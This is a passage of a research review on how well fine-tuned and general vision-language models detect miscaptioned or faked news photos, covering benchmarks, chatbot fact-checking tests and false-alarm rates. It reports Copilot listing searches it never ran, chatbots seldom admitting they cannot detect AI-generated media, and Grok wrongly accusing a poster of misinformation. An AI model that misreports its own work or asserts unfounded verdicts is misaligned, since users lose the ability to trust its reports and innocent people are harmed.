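Software creates the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings by pairing a journalist's caption with a different photo. The caption often names someone the photo doesn't show, and SNIFFER's training explanations describe conflicts of this kind. People who miscaption a photo can instead start from the photo and write text that fits what is visible. Trump's picture did show an attack on Iran, but by a different country and in a different year. A model that has learned to look for the wrong person or place would detect few conflicts in such a pair.

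This likely explains the drop on XFacta, though no experiment has isolated it. The style of the text also changes, from newspaper captions to posts on X. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that scores on synthetic pairs may not reflect performance on real claims.

Qi and colleagues did test SNIFFER on two other datasets, News400 and TamperedNews, where it clearly beat an older method. But those mismatches also came from replacing a news photo with a similar one, so the test couldn't reveal the problem. Xiao and colleagues ran SNIFFER and three other trained detectors on 2,160 posts from XFacta, with these accuracies in percent:

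| System | Training data or model | Real posts | Fake posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues' system | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 87.2 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| LEMMA | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 63.9 | 90.8 | 77.3 |
| MMFakeBench's method | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 61.5 | 75.6 | 68.2 |
| HAMMER | DGM4, news pairs altered by software | 78.2 | 36.1 | 57.2 |
| SNIFFER | NewsCLIPpings | 71.0 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
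| SENs | NewsCLIPpings | 58.4 | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| Mocheg | MOCHEG | 57.6 | 45.5 | 51.7 |

SNIFFER accepted 71% of the real posts and 59% of the fake ones, so its verdict depended only weakly on whether a post was fake.

### How unequal is the comparison?

SNIFFER detects mismatches between a photo and its text, but many of XFacta's fake posts have a false text or a forged photo instead. In the development set, about 48 of the 120 fake posts have an out-of-context image. A perfect mismatch checker that labelled every other post real would get all the real posts and 40% of the fakes right, or 70% overall. SNIFFER's 56.1% is still poor compared with 70%, but the gap is much smaller than the gap to 100%.

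The low end of the zero-shot range is also overstated, because Xiao and colleagues left out 284 posts on which MMFakeBench's method gave an ambiguous answer. Counting those as errors would lower the method's score from 68.2% to about 59%, close to SNIFFER's.

Evidence and model size could explain most of the remaining gap. The best GPT-4o system, with web evidence, scored 88.8%. Without evidence, GPT-4o scored 70.8% on the 240 development posts, and the much smaller Qwen-VL-7B scored 60.8%. Qwen-VL-7B's score is less than 5 points above SNIFFER's, a difference that could be chance with only 240 posts. With evidence, Qwen-VL-7B reached 65.0% on the larger set. But Qwen is newer than InstructBLIP, and Xiao and colleagues don't say what web evidence SNIFFER received.

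The XFacta result shows that a model can gain 41 points on NewsCLIPpings, with training and evidence together, and still score only 6 points above chance on real posts. It doesn't show that fine-tuning made InstructBLIP worse, because XFacta didn't test the untrained InstructBLIP, which may have done no better than guessing.

A fair test would compare the same base model with and without fine-tuning, on the same posts and with the same evidence. The posts would have to be newer than all the training data and include real miscaptioned photos. Researchers should also use the training examples to choose the prompt and yes/no threshold for the version without fine-tuning. Otherwise, some of the benefit credited to fine-tuning may come from a better threshold.

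### The same model, trained and untrained

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, come closer to an equal test. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to separate ideas that conflict, such as "US president" and "football award", and then fine-tuned it on different amounts of data. These are accuracies in percent on NewsCLIPpings:

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, prompt only | None | 47.1 |
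| CORE | 3,000 from three other datasets | 60.3 |
| CORE | 100 from NewsCLIPpings | 64.3 |
| CORE | 750 from NewsCLIPpings | 71.0 |
| CORE | 200,000 from NewsCLIPpings | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, untrained | None | 61.3 |

A hundred examples from the target dataset helped more than 3,000 from others. But some of the skill transferred between datasets. Without any NewsCLIPpings examples, the small model came within a point of a model almost 80 times its size that hadn't been fine-tuned. When Shen and colleagues held out each of the other three datasets in turn, CORE beat that large model by 5 to 7 points. Older trained detectors scored between 40% and 50% on NewsCLIPpings in the same test, so the method of training matters. These datasets are largely artificial, so good transfer between them doesn't guarantee good results on real posts.

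Shen and colleagues also collected 100 recent items from social media, mostly about events in 2025, and CORE judged 74% of them correctly. All 100 were fake, so a checker that always answered "fake" would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often CORE would reject genuine posts.

Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, also compared a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. They took 4,406 captioned news photos and used an image generator to change one detail in each, such as a flag, a uniform or a street sign, so that the photo no longer matched its caption. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to find the changed detail and explain the conflict. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. F1 combines how many of a class's cases the model finds and how often it is right when it names that class, and macro-F1 averages this over the two classes. Always giving the same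 answer would score 33%.

| Model | Details seen in training | New details |
|---|---|---|
| MIC | 94.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, untrained | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, untrained | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| SNIFFER | 46.7 | 44.1 |

The gain of more than 30 points is impressive, but a model could score well on this dataset by recognising traces of the image generator, because every inconsistent image is AI-edited and every consistent one is genuine. MIC did noticeably worse on images from a different generator, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that it had partly adapted to the look of the first one. MIC doesn't rely on such traces alone, since removing the caption also lowered its scores.

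MIC also beat the other models on pictures from 25 events in 2026, but the researchers had edited these in the same way. They didn't test MIC on unaltered photos with wrong captions, so its score can't be compared with GPT-4o's on NewsCLIPpings.

### High scores without a baseline

*MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports 96.1% accuracy after about six minutes of training on four graphics processors. The training updated only 0.12% of Qwen2-VL-7B's parameters and used 3,500 image-caption pairs from DGM4+, which extends DGM4 with mismatches that involve the whole scene or story. Always answering "manipulated" would score about 64% on the paper's validation data, so the model clearly learned more than to give the most common answer.

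It is unknown how much of the model's accuracy comes from fine-tuning, because the paper gives no result for Qwen2-VL-7B without it. The only comparison on this dataset is with HAMMER, which scored 19.1%. HAMMER is a poor baseline because its score is so far below chance that reversing its answers would give about 81%. The best training round was also chosen on the same validation data, and the model wasn't tested on any other dataset.

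Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextGuard-LVLM*, describe a fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for Tahmasebi and colleagues' three entity datasets. They claim gains of 1 to 3 points over InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 without fine-tuning, but in their introduction they describe the findings as "our fabricated yet plausible results", so the figures are not evidence that fine-tuning helps.

The paper also copies its baselines from the earlier study and misreads the columns for cities, countries and continents as three different kinds of consistency check. Even its claimed scores are lower than those of some zero-shot models in that study. For persons in the English articles, the paper claims 0.80, while Mantis with reference images reached 0.84. The paper includes no test outside the three datasets.

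### When fine-tuning pays

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the checker will keep seeing one kind of claim. SNIFFER scores 88.4% on pairs like those in NewsCLIPpings and 56.1% on posts like those in XFacta, while GPT-4o without evidence scores about 83% and 70.5%. On a mixture of the two, SNIFFER would do better only if at least about 73% of the material resembled NewsCLIPpings. The case for SNIFFER would be weaker still if GPT-4o had web evidence.

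A second good reason to fine-tune is the need for a small model, for example when a newsroom wants to run the checker on its own computers. Ordinary fine-tuning on 750 NewsCLIPpings examples, without CORE's extra training, brought Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 60.4%, about the same as the 235-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. A reduced version of the larger SNIFFER, trained on a tenth of the full training set (about 7,100 pairs), performed about as well as earlier detectors that used no web evidence.

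Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer in a required format. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, the untrained InstructBLIP paraphrased the caption instead of giving its verdict in the form requested. MIC writes its verdict, the type of conflict, the visible detail and an explanation in separate fields. It named the right type of conflict for 89.8% of the inconsistent images with familiar details, compared with 19.1% for the untrained model. A developer who needs only a yes or no can get it from the token probabilities without any training.

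Cao and colleagues conclude from the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition that fine-tuning can improve open models for open-ended fact-checking, but that large, closed commercial models remain clearly ahead. The runner-up, ADA-AGGR, experimented with fine-tuning but used Gemini 3 Pro in its entry. The organisers still think open models are worth developing because they are cheaper to run and more transparent.

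Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing time. Zeng and colleagues made their own mismatches because fact-checked examples of AI-generated misinformation were too few and too sparsely labelled for training. AVerImaTeC contains real claims, but only 1.6% of its 793 training claims are "supported", so fine-tuning on them would provide about 13 true examples.

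## How do these checkers fail when people rely on them?

In a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test published in Columbia Journalism Review in August 2025, only 14 of 280 chatbot answers about news photos were fully correct, meaning they had the right place, date and photographer. The researchers used ten photos that photojournalists from major agencies had taken at the kind of event that attracts misinformation. They asked the chatbots whether each photo was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. A fact-checker could find the place, date and photographer fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

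The seven chatbots were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5, the newer ChatGPT version, was fully correct just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot got the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six together gave about three.

This test is harder than checking a caption, because a caption already names a place, a date or an event, and the checker only has to decide whether that detail fits the photo. It never has to name the photographer. A score of 5% therefore doesn't mean that these chatbots would misjudge 95% of captions. But checking a caption involves many of the same steps, so it can go wrong in the same ways.

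### From a wrong clue to a wrong event

Reverse image search turns a photo's colours, shapes and patterns into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches. Most of the chatbots instead described the photo in words and searched the web for those words. One ChatGPT version, o4-mini-high, mistook a photo of a house destroyed by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because both fit the description of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. A search like this could appear to confirm a caption that falsely places the photo in Ukraine.

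A checker can identify useful clues in a photo and still get the location wrong by giving too much weight to a misleading one. Given a photo of the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Perplexity used a Spanish number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water to identify the flood, then found the date and the photographer. This was its only full success on the ten photos. Grok picked up many of the same clues but relied too heavily on a shirt reading "Venice Beach" and answered that the photo showed floods in Venice, Italy.

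Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 photo of Pope Leo XIV but identified him as Francis or Benedict XVI. They also got the date and photographer wrong. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on far more pictures of the earlier popes. A labelled portrait of Leo might have prevented the mistake, if the models could compare faces well enough.

Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photos AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that it had found no copy in reputable outlets. Sometimes a chatbot accepted a screenshot of a photo but rejected the downloaded file, or the reverse.

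Copilot's answers included searches it had never made. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, it listed results from the file's metadata, three reverse image search engines and US copyright records. The uploaded screenshot had no such metadata. Copilot concluded that someone called John Smith had taken the photo at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. To show users how a checker reached its verdict, developers should therefore take the list of searches from the software's log, not from the model's account.

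### Claims that nobody has debunked yet

In February 2026, Full Fact began testing models on claims it was checking. Shortly before publishing its findings on a claim, reporters sent a neutral question that a reader might ask to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). They asked again after publication. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months, but Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

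Of the 33 errors listed from before publication, 14 involve faked pictures or videos, 13 involve unaltered material from another event or a work of fiction, and six involve only text. The unaltered material is most relevant here. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march in Britain for one of a May 2026 march with the same name. Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT supplied an Israeli news outlet, a date and a street name. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

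Some answers improved once Full Fact's articles were online, often because the models cited them. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window later rejected it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still misdated the march and called the market fire AI-generated. A model that depends on finding a fact-check is least useful in the first hours after a false post appears, before anyone has checked it.

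OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and that its prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows, which might explain why ChatGPT mistook an AI-generated image of a political rally for a car boot sale. Even so, a reliable checker would tell the user that it couldn't see the picture.

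Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the website version of Gemini consistently debunked the same claims. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of many of them were already online. The retest therefore provides little evidence of how Gemini would have answered before those fact-checks were published.

In a case from September 2026, Novak (2026) asked chatbots about a viral image of the president and his assistant in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*. Claude leaned towards "real", citing anatomically consistent hands as one reason, although one hand appears to have six fingers. ChatGPT and Copilot gave similar answers, while Gemini allowed that the image might be AI-generated. Novak considers it probably fake, but notes that someone could have added the extra finger by sharpening a blurry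 original.

Ten days later, Grok firmly identified an altered photo of a White House state dinner as real, as Novak found in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass* (2026). Someone had changed a Getty Images photo so that Elon Musk seemed to be balancing cutlery on his finger. Grok's response cited the people, clothing and room as matching the documented event, which they did because the original photo was taken there. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the image, and Copilot's response was that there wasn't enough evidence.

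OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT can't detect AI-generated material, but chatbots themselves rarely mention such limits. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. The chatbots disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated videos in at most 13% of the tests. All the videos were fake, so the test doesn't show how often the chatbots would mistake genuine videos for AI-generated ones.

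Chatbots seem to do better with false stories in plain text than with photos. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. One likely reason they do better with text is that a web search can find published rebuttals of a well-known story, whereas tracing a photo requires searching with the picture itself.

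### When the text overrides the photo

Even when a model can read a photo correctly, false text may change its answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested this with 920 multiple-choice questions about photos that eleven models had all answered correctly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for a plausible wrong answer. For a photo of a bird in flight, for example, the message argued that the bird was sitting.

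The messages came in four styles: insistent repetition, a logical argument, a claim to expertise and an emotional appeal. After a single message, average accuracy across the models and styles fell from 100% to 51.7%. The table gives accuracy in percent for five models. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt also included an instruction to examine the image carefully and answer according to what the model saw.

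| Model | Repetition | Logical argument | All four styles | All four, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6 | 45.4 | 64.7 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 22.9 |

Zhang and colleagues write that repetition mainly sways the proprietary models. Their table shows this for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a logical argument swayed the two smaller proprietary models more than repetition did. The warning helped every model it was tried on, by 4 to 9 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were still wrong most of the time.

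Captions may have a weaker effect than these messages, because a caption states something once, while the messages contain arguments and insistent claims that the model is wrong. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A confidence threshold wouldn't catch all of these errors. By the fourth round of messages, InternVL3-8B's confidence was in the highest band for 28.7% of the wrong answers it had switched to. This is another reason to have the model describe the photo before it is given the caption.

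### Misreading the picture

Describing the photo first helps only if the model reads it correctly, and current models still make mistakes that people rarely make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

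Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, which is enough to overlook a sixth finger.

More reasoning did little to correct these errors. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model can correct a calculation error by reasoning longer, but this doesn't help much if it has misread the picture.

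Models also differed widely in how consistently they read images. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision sets and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62.4%. Small error rates add up when a caption check depends on several details.

The models usually gave no warning when they were wrong, so someone who relied on the tone of an answer would miss most of the errors. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

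These rates don't carry over directly to news photos, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and most of the images were AI-generated. A model sorted the errors by cause, though a second model found almost the same share of perception errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 questions on basic visual perception, also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that are easy for people.

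### How many alarms are right?

Even a checker that catches nine out of ten false posts will mostly raise false alarms if false posts are rare. Suppose that 5% of posts are false, so that 1,000 posts include 50 false ones and 950 genuine ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

false posts flagged / (false posts flagged + genuine posts flagged)

The table applies this to GPT-4o's accuracy on XFacta posts. Without evidence, GPT-4o correctly classified 90.8% of fake posts and 50.8% of real ones. In Xiao and colleagues' system, which adds web evidence, it correctly classified 90.4% of fake posts and 87.2% of real ones.

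| Checker | False posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without evidence | 45 | 467 | 9% |
| GPT-4o with web evidence | 45 | 122 | 27% |

Web evidence barely changes how many false posts the checker catches, but it removes about three quarters of false alarms. The checker would have to accept about 95% of genuine posts for half of its alarms to be correct.

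The real posts in XFacta resemble the fake ones by design, so there may be fewer false alarms on an ordinary feed. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on which posts are checked. If people submit only posts they already doubt, and half of those are false, 65% of the alarms would be correct without evidence and 88% with it. A platform that scans every post therefore needs a much more accurate checker than fact-checkers need for posts they already suspect.

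*Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 to fact-check individual posts. In the same research, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). But these figures cover posts in general, so they don't show how well Grok checks photos.

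A false alarm about a genuine photo can do serious harm. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photo of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts called it AI-generated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), later verification confirmed the photo was authentic, but the victims had been forced to prove their loss was real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok reportedly attributed an authentic photo of the graves to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia.

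A wrong answer can also discredit the person who posted the photo. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, from the Australian news agency AAP, describes how Grok misidentified a picture of a girl in Gaza as a 2014 photo of a Yazidi girl in Iraq. Grok named a Reuters photographer, cited "multiple fact-checks" and accused the account that had posted the picture of spreading misinformation. The false attribution then spread widely.

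### What trained fact-checkers get from them

Reverse image search finds nothing if a photo has no earlier copy online, which is common when someone posts a picture during an event. A fact-checker then has to work from the signs, vegetation and buildings in the photo. A model can help by comparing all of these clues at once with what it learned in training. In the Tow Center's test, most of the chatbots read out-of-focus text in a photo of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact location.

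Foeke Postma, an investigator at Bellingcat, told Columbia Journalism Review that he uses the models to interpret details he might not notice immediately. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, described their reasoning as often "just a first draft" that is valuable when it offers a place or a clue to verify. He warned that people without some expertise can't tell when a model is making things up. In *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), researchers similarly said the tools can help professionals locate images quickly but can't replace them.

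A professional fact-checker treats the model's answer as a lead. If the model suggests Valencia, the fact-checker can look up the number plate format, compare the buildings with street-level pictures and search for press photos of the flood. A professional would also know that a "Venice Beach" shirt is weak evidence of where a photo was taken.

The clues need checking too. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. According to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also gave the text in the video as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. An Arabic reader could have caught that error by looking at the video. Researchers confirmed the location of the photo of the graves in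 Minab with satellite imagery and related visual evidence.
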